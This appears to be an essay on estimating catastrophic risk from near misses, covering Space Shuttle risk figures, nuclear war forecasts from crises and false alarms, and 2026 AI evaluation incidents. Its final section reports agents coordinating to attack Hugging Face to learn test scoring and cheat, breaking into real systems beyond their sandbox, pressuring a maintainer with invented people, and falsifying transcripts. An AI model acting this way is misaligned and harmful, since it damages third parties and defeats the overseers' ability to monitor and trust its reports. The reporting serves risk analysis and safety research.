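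A 1985 NASA analysis put the probability of a fracture in a booster's casing or joints at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, noted that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Working engineers told him the risk was about 1 in 100. In March 1986, five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer still told Congress that 1 in 1,000 was probably "a little pessimistic". He described 1 in 100,000 as the design objective, so the figure was at least partly a target that managers had come to treat as an estimate.

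### Eroded seals and falling foam

Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Hot gas had burned through both rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the boosters. IEEE Spectrum describes a long history of erosion in these rings, which the original design had not allowed for. The damage tended to be worse in cold weather, and NASA launched Challenger at a record low temperature. The investigating commission kept asking why nobody had systematically compared the damage with the temperature before the accident.

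An eroded ring was a precursor in the same sense as a punctured tank on Concorde. The Shuttle had gone one step down a chain and the rest had held. A grader in the style of the reactor programme would have asked how likely the second ring was to fail once the first had eroded, and she would have had to notice that both rings sat in the same joint on the same cold morning. The second ring was a much weaker safeguard than it looked if cold could disable both. NASA instead counted these flights as successes. (Psychologists have since tested how near misses make people complacent, a subject that belongs with the errors discussed later.)

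The second loss followed a similar pattern. Insulating foam had been breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive, and debris strikes increased sharply. NASA later estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80 percent. NASA kept flying, and a 1998 risk assessment put the odds of a loss at 1 in 234. In 2003 a piece of foam broke open the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the orbiter on its way back to Earth.

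### The recalculation

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analyst Hamlin estimated the risk of the earlier flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011). She adjusted the then-current risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, to match the Shuttle's design at each earlier stage. Benjamin and colleagues report her results as a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger. The redesign after that accident cut the risk by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. By the last flights, the risk was 1 in 90.

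Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mainly after the accidents, because NASA had not dealt with the largest dangers before then. Repeated flights make a vehicle safer only if people act on what they learn from them.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeats different figures from a February 2011 report in the newspaper *Florida Today*: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These probably come from an earlier version of the same calculation. The newspaper said that the Shuttle had become 10 times safer, which matches a fall in risk from 1 in 9 to 1 in 90. Hamlin's abstract says "almost an order of magnitude", which better fits a fall from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. The versions differ on whether the risk rose or fell in the early years. A rise is plausible, since disabling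 the ejection seats after the first few flights made the Shuttle more dangerous. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, because both versions imply between two and three expected losses in the first 25 flights.

### One loss in 25 flights

There was only one. The table shows how well each estimate fits that record, if the risk was the same on every flight.

| Risk per flight | Source | Chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights |
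|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Higher of the Wiggins figures, for one booster | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 20% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | NASA's recalculation | 20% |

A single accident was enough to discredit the managers' figure, but the record fits a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 10 equally well. At 1 in 100, the programme was unlucky to lose a Shuttle so soon, while at 1 in 10 the first 24 flights had only an 8 percent chance of all succeeding. Any reason to prefer 1 in 10 has to come from what engineers learned about the seals and the foam.

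Hindsight could have distorted that knowledge. People who know that a joint failed can easily see the signs that it would, and may give the failure too high a probability. The model covers in detail the two dangers that killed crews, partly because they killed crews. It may still omit an equally serious danger that never led to an accident. Hamlin acknowledges that it is easy to look back after 30 years and point to risks that are now obvious. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told *Florida Today* that there had been "no way to know at the time".

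Shannon was right that nobody in 1981 could have derived the figure of 1 in 10. But people could have known that 1 in 100,000 was far too optimistic, and some did. The Wiggins study had the failure rates of similar rockets. At those rates, each of the Shuttle's two boosters would fail once in every 34 to 59 launches, so the chance of losing a Shuttle to its boosters alone was between 1 in 17 and 1 in 30. NASA had this estimate before Challenger flew, but the overseeing committee replaced it with a guess.

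The recalculated figure may well be somewhat high. If we first treat 1 in 10 and 1 in 35 as equally likely, one loss in 25 flights favours 1 in 35 by nearly two to one. The recalculated figure also describes a typical flight with the early design. The past chance was surely higher on the morning of 28 January 1986, when there was ice on the launch pad. A past chance depends on which conditions we hold fixed, as it does for the Cuban missile crisis.

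### What a careful assessment would have missed

Benjamin estimated what a thorough NASA risk assessment would have shown before each launch. He took Hamlin's recalculated risks and replaced the entries for booster failure and debris strikes, the two causes of the accidents, with the low values they had after NASA's repairs. These values stood in for what analysts would have believed if no accident had happened. Hamlin's total for the 25th flight was about five times the reduced total, so if the risk was 1 in 10, a careful assessment would have given about 1 in 50. For the 87th flight, Hamlin's total was three times the reduced total.

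The factor of five is a ratio between two outputs of a model, so any hindsight in the recalculation affects it too. It also depends on the assumption that careful analysts would have missed both dangers, though they might have caught the booster problem, given the history of eroded seals. Still, the simple failure rate of other solid rockets would have come closer to 1 in 10 than the detailed assessment that Benjamin reconstructs.

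Uncrewed rockets provide a better test, because enough of them have exploded. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. They compared the early failure rates of several rocket families with the part that known risks could explain:

- For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the total was about 10 times the known part.
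- For the American Atlas, it was about three times.
- For Delta, the two were about equal. Delta was an improved version of Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, so its designers had already seen most of the surprises.

For both the rockets and the Shuttle, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each hidden fault after it caused trouble. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, agree that new rockets have failed far more often than risk assessments predicted. They explain that the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have fixed its early faults.

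Benjamin and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. For a new system with novel technology, a tight schedule and managers who don't put safety first, the total risk is likely to be about five times the assessed risk, and up to 10 times in extreme cases. After about 125 flights, if the failure rate has levelled off, no correction is necessary. Applying the rule to an old machine would count faults that engineers have already removed, which is the reverse of the industry's mistake with reactors.

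### Allowing for a flawed argument

A multiplier of five would not have rescued the managers' estimate. Five times 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 20,000, still hopelessly low. Ord and colleagues have a formula that works better for very small numbers. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report's estimate is one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

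Now take a NASA official in 1985 who is 99 percent sure that the managers' reasoning is sound. If it isn't, she falls back on the record of other solid rockets, which for two boosters means at least 1 in 30. Her estimate should be

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/30 = about 1 in 2,900.

If she is only 90 percent sure, it is about 1 in 300. She can see that 1 in 100,000 is untenable as a forecast just by admitting a small chance that her colleagues are mistaken, even if she knows nothing about O-rings.

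To estimate how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues look first at retractions of scientific papers. The rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model gives an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though mistakes can kill. From this, Ord and colleagues suggest that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonable chance of error for a single simple calculation, and a risk assessment contains many calculations.

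They also separate three ways for an argument to fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

In the engineering cases, the model was usually the weak part of the estimate. Aérospatiale's engineers may have calculated correctly what a small leak would do, but the tank burst instead of leaking. The Reactor Safety Study was roughly right about the accidents it covered, but it had no good way to represent operators who misread their instruments.

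Doubts about an argument are more likely to raise a very low estimate than to lower it, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. If the estimate is 30 percent, they may be equally likely to raise or lower it. An argument that could be wrong can still offer some reassurance. A second argument that doesn't rely on the first reduces the chance that both are flawed, though two risk assessments that copy their failure rates from the same handbook would not count as independent.

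The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. For the Shuttle, it could be estimated from other rockets. For reactors, we can work backwards from the observed rate of 1 in 5,000. An analyst in 1975 would have forecast that rate by accepting the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 but allowing a 16 percent chance that the study was flawed and the true rate was 1 in 1,000. Both the 16 percent and the 1 in 1,000 would have been reasonable guesses at the time, but so would other numbers that gave a forecast several times higher or lower.

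## From past crises to a forecast of nuclear war

People who forecast nuclear war have to estimate its probability in the coming years from how dangerous they think past crises and false alarms were. They can't check their estimates against a record of accidents, as reactor analysts eventually could.

The forecast uses a retrospective estimate as q, the escalation probability. Hellman counts the Cuban missile crisis as the only major crisis in the 66 years from 1955, so r, the annual rate of such crises, is about 1.5 percent. If the next crisis of that size is as likely to end in war as the Cuban crisis was, Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even give an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Bundy's estimate of one in 100 gives 0.015 percent. Over 50 years, Kennedy's odds imply a 22 to 32 percent chance of nuclear war, and Bundy's estimate implies a chance below 1 percent.

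People argue less about the crisis rate, r, but it is at least as uncertain. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one crisis in 66 years is consistent with an average of anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years. Even if historians settled the argument between Kennedy and Bundy, the forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

Forecasting with r times q also assumes that r and q will be the same in the coming years as in the past period they came from. Hellman makes this constant-risk assumption openly.

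### Hellman's 1 percent

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss, with heads for a nuclear war and tails for none. We can infer little about the chance of heads from sixty-six tails in a row, but we would know more if we had watched how the coin landed. If it fell flat on tails every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads was a real possibility.

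Hellman thinks the world came close to nuclear war in 1962, and he lists 25 other risks from 1961 to 2021. In June 1999, for example, the American general Wesley Clark ordered the British general Mike Jackson to take action at Pristina airport in Kosovo that could have led to fighting with Russian troops. Jackson refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman roughly estimates that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that another officer in Jackson's place would have obeyed. An analyst would then have to estimate how likely it was that obeying the order would have caused a battle, and that the battle would have caused a major crisis.

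However, his forecast uses only one of these near misses directly. It has three steps:

1. The annual risk is probably below 10 percent. At 10 percent, the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would be about one in 1,000.
2. The annual risk is probably above 0.1 percent. At one major crisis in 66 years, the next 1,000 years would bring 15, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.
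3. The remaining power of ten is 1 percent. Hellman lets this stand for anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

Even at the lower end of that range, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 25 percent chance of experiencing a major nuclear war. The chance would be 92 percent at the upper end.

The first step is sound, and even cautious, since 66 years of survival already count strongly against anything above 4.4 percent. The second step is much weaker. Hellman supports it with the dangers of October 1962, so it depends on the same disputed estimate of q that the forecast was supposed to get around:

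| Escalation probability (q) | Chance of at least one war in 15 crises | Annual risk, with one crisis in 66 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 14% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 79% | 0.15% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | over 99.9% | 0.8% |

War is more likely than not over 15 crises only if q is above about 4.5 percent. Someone who agrees with Bundy can expect 15 such crises to end peacefully and has no reason to accept the lower bound.

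Even if 15 crises would probably bring at least one war, that doesn't show that the annual risk is above 0.1 percent, because a risk of 0.1 percent already implies a 63 percent chance of war in 1,000 years. For major crises alone to produce a risk of 1 percent a year, q would have to be 66 percent, which is above even Kennedy's higher figure.

Hellman can reply that 0.5 to 0.8 percent rounds to 1 percent in an estimate this crude, and that smaller crises and false alarms must add some risk. Both replies seem fair to me, but they can persuade only someone who already agrees with Kennedy.

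The 1 percent figure also depends heavily on the bounds, because it is the midpoint between 10 and 0.1 percent on a logarithmic scale. With Bundy's 0.015 percent as the lower bound, the midpoint would be 0.4 percent.

Hellman's own estimates have risen. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a wiki page that collects such estimates, gives his 2008 range as 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. He explains that he chose conservative numbers then to avoid appearing alarmist, and now tries to be as accurate as possible. The increase therefore probably reflects his decision to stop erring low more than new evidence about crises.

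### Forecasts from false alarms

Major crises are rare but false alarms are common, so some researchers have tried to forecast inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Lundgren reports that Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott used American false alarms from 1978 to 1983 to estimate that such a war had about a 50 percent chance of starting during a 30-day crisis. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler later analysed the same data with additional methods. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* gives their estimate of the risk as 0.0001 to 7 percent a year. The risk can't have been 7 percent a year throughout the past 70 years, because the chance of a war by now would then have been 99 percent.

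Even with so many near misses, the ends of the range differ by a factor of 70,000, because counting false alarms does little by itself to limit the annual risk. Suppose that officers handle 1,000 false alarms in ten years and none leads to war. By the usual standard, this rules out a q above about 0.3 percent. But with 100 alarms a year, the annual risk could still be as high as 30 percent, roughly the same limit as we would get from ten peaceful years without counting any alarms. To get a lower figure, the analyst has to judge how often people would believe an alarm and what they would do next, which can't be worked out from the number of alarms.

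The estimate for a 30-day crisis has another weakness. Lundgren dates the greatest pressure to launch on warning, before incoming missiles could land, to the years from 1976 to 1989, and no Cold War crisis occurred in that period. The false alarms happened in calm years, so the researchers had to guess how officers would have treated them in a crisis. Because a crisis never coincided with the greatest pressure to launch on warning, the world's survival is not evidence about how dangerous that combination would be.

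### Lundgren's two totals

Lundgren uses both crises and false alarms. He counts all the other Cold War crises together as one more Cuban crisis and, after allowing for their peaceful endings, estimates a 14 percent chance that one of them would have led to deliberate nuclear war. Combining this with his 35 percent for mishaps gives 44 percent over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3 percent a year. The total falls to 7 percent when he halves or doubles each of seven inputs to lower the risk, and rises to 91 percent when he does so to raise it.

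He calls the 44 percent "incurred risk" because he takes the crises and mishaps that actually happened as given. His second total, "expected risk", is also retrospective, but it allows for events that could have happened and didn't, such as a conventional war between the great powers or a crisis in the 1980s. It comes to 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

The absence of a crisis in the 1980s matters a great deal in this model. Lundgren puts the chance of nuclear war in the actual Cuban crisis at 14 percent (mishaps included), but at 37 percent for a similar crisis between the same two states under pressure to launch on warning. In the second case, q is more than twice as high because leaders would have had less time to find out that an alarm was false.

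Lundgren comes closest to a forecast when he imagines the Cold War lasting another 22 years. He generously assumes that officers would have learned to handle false missile warnings perfectly outside a crisis, but still gets a 44 percent chance of nuclear war. That is 2.6 percent a year, twice the incurred risk of 1.3 percent. Part of the difference comes from including conventional war, and part from the chance of a crisis under launch on warning. So even with the same model and the same near misses, the incurred risk would have been a poor forecast.

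*Time to nuclear Armageddon* nevertheless lists Lundgren's 61 percent over 66 years as 1.4 percent a year, in the same table as estimates for the year ahead.

### Whether the risk has stayed the same

Hellman knows that the risk has varied enormously from year to year, but he assumes a constant risk because nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come. This is a good reason to use an average if the risk rises and falls unpredictably, but not if it follows a trend.

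*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states that even a very low annual likelihood of catastrophe makes it nearly certain over enough years if that likelihood is "nondecreasing". This condition is necessary. If the annual risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every 20 years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about 25 percent.

The record of crises is too short to show whether there is such a trend. The one crisis that Hellman counts came in the eighth of his 66 years. At a constant rate, a single crisis would have a 12 percent chance of coming that early, so its timing is not very surprising. Hellman notes that some people would also count the Berlin crisis of 1961. The two crises were hardly independent, since they came a year apart and involved the same two leaders. If they had been independent, the chance of both coming in the first eight years at a constant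 rate would have been 1.5 percent, and their timing would have been good evidence that crises have become rarer.

A forecaster therefore has to look at what has changed. Congress ordered a study of how to analyse nuclear risks, and the resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), includes a history from which most of this table comes:

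| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis | Lower q, because leaders can clear up a misunderstanding sooner |
| The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons | Lower q, because a local commander can't easily use one without permission |
| The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, after several accidents | Lower r, with fewer accidents that could be mistaken for an attack |
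| Both superpowers built forces that could survive a first strike | Lower q, because striking first gains less, but a worse war if one starts |
| Both built faster warning systems, and the United States kept the option to launch on warning | Higher r from false alarms; q could go either way |
| In 1991 President George H. W. Bush pledged to eliminate battlefield nuclear weapons and took bombers off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with cuts of his own | Lower q, with fewer weapons near any fighting |
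| India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006 | Higher r, with more disputes that could turn nuclear |
| The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia then dropped the START II arms treaty | Probably higher r and q, with less predictable forces |

The loss of START II shows how a treaty can affect q. The treaty would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles are tempting targets because an attacker can destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. If every land-based missile had a single warhead, an attacker would use up its missiles at least as fast as it destroyed the other side's, and would gain little by striking first.

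Warning systems are the hardest item to judge. They produce false alarms and encourage leaders to act within minutes, but a second, independent system also lets officers recognise a false alarm. Arsenal size is less informative about the probability q than people often assume. Large cuts would mean fewer deaths in an all-out war, but they could leave q unchanged or even raise it if the remaining weapons were easier to destroy.

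Nobody seems to have estimated the combined effect of these changes. The National Academies committee found few if any unclassified assessments of how American efforts to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons in the 1990s affected the risk of nuclear war. It also knew of none for NATO's 1979 decision to deploy missiles in Europe. Caughley (2023), in *Calculating Nuclear Risk*, concludes that the risk is "greater than ever before", because strategic stability is more tenuous and complex than it was during the Cold War. That could be true compared with an average Cold War year, but it would be much harder to defend compared with the last week of October 1962.

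Dropping the constant-risk assumption also weakens the optimists' evidence. Anyone who thinks the risk changed fundamentally in 1991 can no longer use the earlier years without nuclear war as evidence about today's risk, and has to estimate q without the Cuban crisis. The 35 years since 1991 rule out only an annual risk above about 8 percent, whereas Hellman's 66 years rule out one above 4.4 percent.

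### Learning from a near miss

A near miss can lower the risk of war in later crises if it frightens people into repairing what nearly failed. Suppose that a crisis can lead to war in three independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance: the leaders misunderstand each other, a commander uses a weapon without permission, or one side deliberately attacks. Then q is 27 percent. After a crisis that ends peacefully, the two governments install a hotline, which cuts the chance of war through misunderstanding to 5 percent, and put locks on their weapons, which cut the chance of war through unauthorized use to 1 percent. The chance of a deliberate attack stays at 10 percent. In the next crisis, q is 15 percent.

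A historian who puts the past chance at 27 percent and a forecaster who uses 15 percent can agree about everything, because repairs made in between can explain the difference. But if crises also become twice as frequent, perhaps because more countries have nuclear weapons, the annual risk ends up slightly higher than before the repairs.

Governments can learn only from dangers they know about. For three decades American officials knew nothing of the battlefield warheads on Cuba or the torpedo on B-59, so they drew lessons from a crisis they thought was less dangerous than it had been. Some of the changes they made afterward may, by luck, have reduced the hidden dangers too.

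People can also draw the wrong lesson. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned the Soviets against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and a month later he regretted it because the warning had limited his choices. A leader could learn from this to avoid public ultimatums, but could also conclude from the same crisis that the other side gives way if you are firm enough, and take more risks next time. Clark expected the Russians to back down at Pristina. Hellman thinks Clark was probably right, but points out that an analyst would have to estimate that probability and ask what would have happened if the Russians had not backed down.

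Repairs often fix only the fault that caused the last scare. The exercise tape and the faulty chip caused false alarms only seven months apart, and fixing the first fault did not prevent the second alarm. The practice of checking the sensors, however, showed both times that the alarm was false.

Safeguards in one country do not protect another. In January 2018 people in Hawaii received a false warning of a North Korean missile. According to the National Academies committee, the American government didn't overreact because other sensors showed no attack, the officers responsible immediately admitted their mistake, and officials thought an attack on Hawaii unlikely. The committee then imagines the same false alarm in North Korea. The country has fewer independent sensors, an officer there might be afraid to admit an error, and President Trump's recent statements had made an American attack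 seem plausible. A forecaster who estimated q from the American record would be far too optimistic about a false alarm in North Korea.

Finally, governments can abandon what they learned. American and Russian cooperation on securing nuclear materials almost ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A forecast that allows for learning should also allow for forgetting, which probably becomes more likely the longer the world goes without a serious scare.

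### Estimates that nobody can score

Forecasters normally check their accuracy by comparing their probabilities with what happens. If they are well calibrated, events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. If a forecaster gave every major nuclear crisis a 10 percent chance of ending in war, 29 crises would have to end peacefully before the record counted clearly against her. At Hellman's rate, that would take about 1,900 years.

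Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, tested how much experts agree without this kind of feedback. In three workshops run by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, 36 people took part, including skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. They read about imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance of moving up a ladder with five further steps:

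1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear attack on a US state

These are estimates of q only, since every scenario starts with a crisis under way. The exercise used no formal record of near misses, although participants could draw on whatever history they knew.

For one of the China scenarios, the estimates of an attack on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the scenario ran once a second, the average wait for an attack would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Some of this gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because anyone who estimates one in 10 billion or one in a quadrillion presumably just means "never". Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also magnifies ordinary disagreements. If one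 expert gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance and another gives each 1 percent, their overall estimates are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion.

But participants also disagreed about how a war would start. On average, each gave 70 to 75 percent of the total probability to the route they thought most likely, yet for every scenario, participants as a group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. Those who knew more about forecasting or nuclear policy did not give visibly different estimates.

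In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records gave similarly wide-ranging estimates of the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

Governments use such numbers anyway. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew that November without being encircled, so nobody can know whether 50 percent was a good estimate.

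Kwong and colleagues still defend forecasting. They argue that forecasters disagree because so little is understood about escalation, and that experts who avoid numbers only hide the disagreement. This seems right, but it is a reason to make forecasts, not to trust any particular one. Forecasters could at least test themselves on the lower steps of escalation, such as clashes and nuclear alerts, which happen often enough for forecasts to be scored. Those who did badly would deserve less trust about the higher steps, though even those who did well might be wrong about them.

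Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that Bayesian methods can help a person adjust her own estimate, but that there is no way to decide between different people's estimates and therefore no way to combine them. The claim that we can't decide between estimates is a little too strong, since the record does count against the highest ones. But it can't do much to rule out the low ones, and combining estimates is a problem. Lundgren's ordinary average of Bundy's and Kennedy's figures is 21 percent, which gives an annual risk of 0.3 percent. The geometric mean, which averages on a scale of powers of ten, is 6.5 percent, which gives an annual risk of 0.1 percent. We can't determine which average to use from the history of the crisis.

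The National Academies committee was also doubtful. It listed order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's among the available methods, but concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war and that it is unclear how relevant an overall figure is to policy. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how much one measure would reduce the risk compared with another.

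Hellman would answer that even a crude figure can matter, because a risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable and a risk of 1 percent would not. He has a point, even for readers who reject his 1 percent. One of the figures Lundgren uses for the deaths in a nuclear war is 300 million. With that toll and one crisis like that of 1962 every 66 years, Bundy's estimate of the risk in 1962 implies an average of about 45,000 deaths a year, and Kennedy's implies at least 1.5 million. Either number would justify a large effort to prevent nuclear war.

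To choose between a better hotline and a new treaty, however, a government needs to know how much each would lower r or q, which neither figure shows. The Carnegie workshops suggest that experts find this difficult too. At the later workshops, Kwong and colleagues told participants which step on the ladder mattered most according to the participants' own numbers, and asked for one practical way to make that step less likely. Many struggled to think of one, and participants mostly recommended what they would probably have recommended before the exercise.

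## AI incidents as evidence about AI catastrophe

Nuclear forecasters can debate what the Cuban missile crisis shows about the risk of nuclear war. People who forecast an AI catastrophe had very little comparable evidence until 2026, when AI systems under test broke into the computers of several real organisations.

### Forecasts made without a record

Most forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, or individuals' estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, wording its questions about extinction differently for different respondents. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts argued with superforecasters, people who have predicted other events unusually well. More recently Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave his estimate in a post on X, quoted in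 Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The survey and tournament figures are medians.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not stated | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | Not stated | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
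| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |

The second row describes a narrower event than the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The respondents apparently had no basis firm enough to keep their answers consistent.

If the risk were spread evenly over each forecast's period, Hubinger's figure would come to at least 1 percent a year, the AI experts' to 0.04 percent and the superforecasters' to 0.005 percent. But few people in this debate think the risk is spread evenly, so dividing a forecast for 2100 by the number of years doesn't give a forecast for the next decade.

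None of these numbers is based on a record of catastrophes, because there is no such record. The survey and the tournament came before the incidents of 2026. Hubinger's estimate came after some of them, but the reason he gave was that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means giving a system far more capable than humans the goals its developers intend.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

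In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for its public products.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents managed to exchange messages and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The attack was pointless, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because most agents already had the right answers by other means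 and the scoring program didn't make the extra check they were trying to get around.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data and credentials. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

It is unclear what stopped the attack. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems and had administrator access to one cluster of computers by 19 July. That day, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face.

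Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand the messages.

OpenAI later tested what its missing safeguards would have done. The instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The monitoring system OpenAI now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are reasons to lower a forecast, as long as OpenAI keeps these safeguards on in future tests, but they don't change how high the risk was in July, when the safeguards were off.

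### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

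The most serious harm was to a company with the same name as a fictional target. In four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real each time but carried on. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's automatic checks removed it about an hour later. In the third, the model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which, according to Hindustan Times, a model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

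The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI then received a security alert about unusual outgoing data and ended all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

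AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. As with Petrov's refusal in 1983, it is unclear whether most people in the maintainer's position would also have refused. But in the maintainer's case, someone could find out by sending similar code to other maintainers who had agreed to take part in a test and counting how many accepted it.

### Steps that nobody has observed

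For any of these incidents to become an existential catastrophe, the agents would have had to keep running despite attempts to shut them down and have the means to do enormous damage. They would also have needed a goal that led them to cause it, whereas the agents at OpenAI were pursuing a passing score.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries in June 2026. Some came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which it runs outside its operators' control. The agents appeared to be far from able to set up one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs.

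A month later, agents at OpenAI came closer to that last step when they worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. So a forecaster who had relied on the June list would have had to revise it almost at once.

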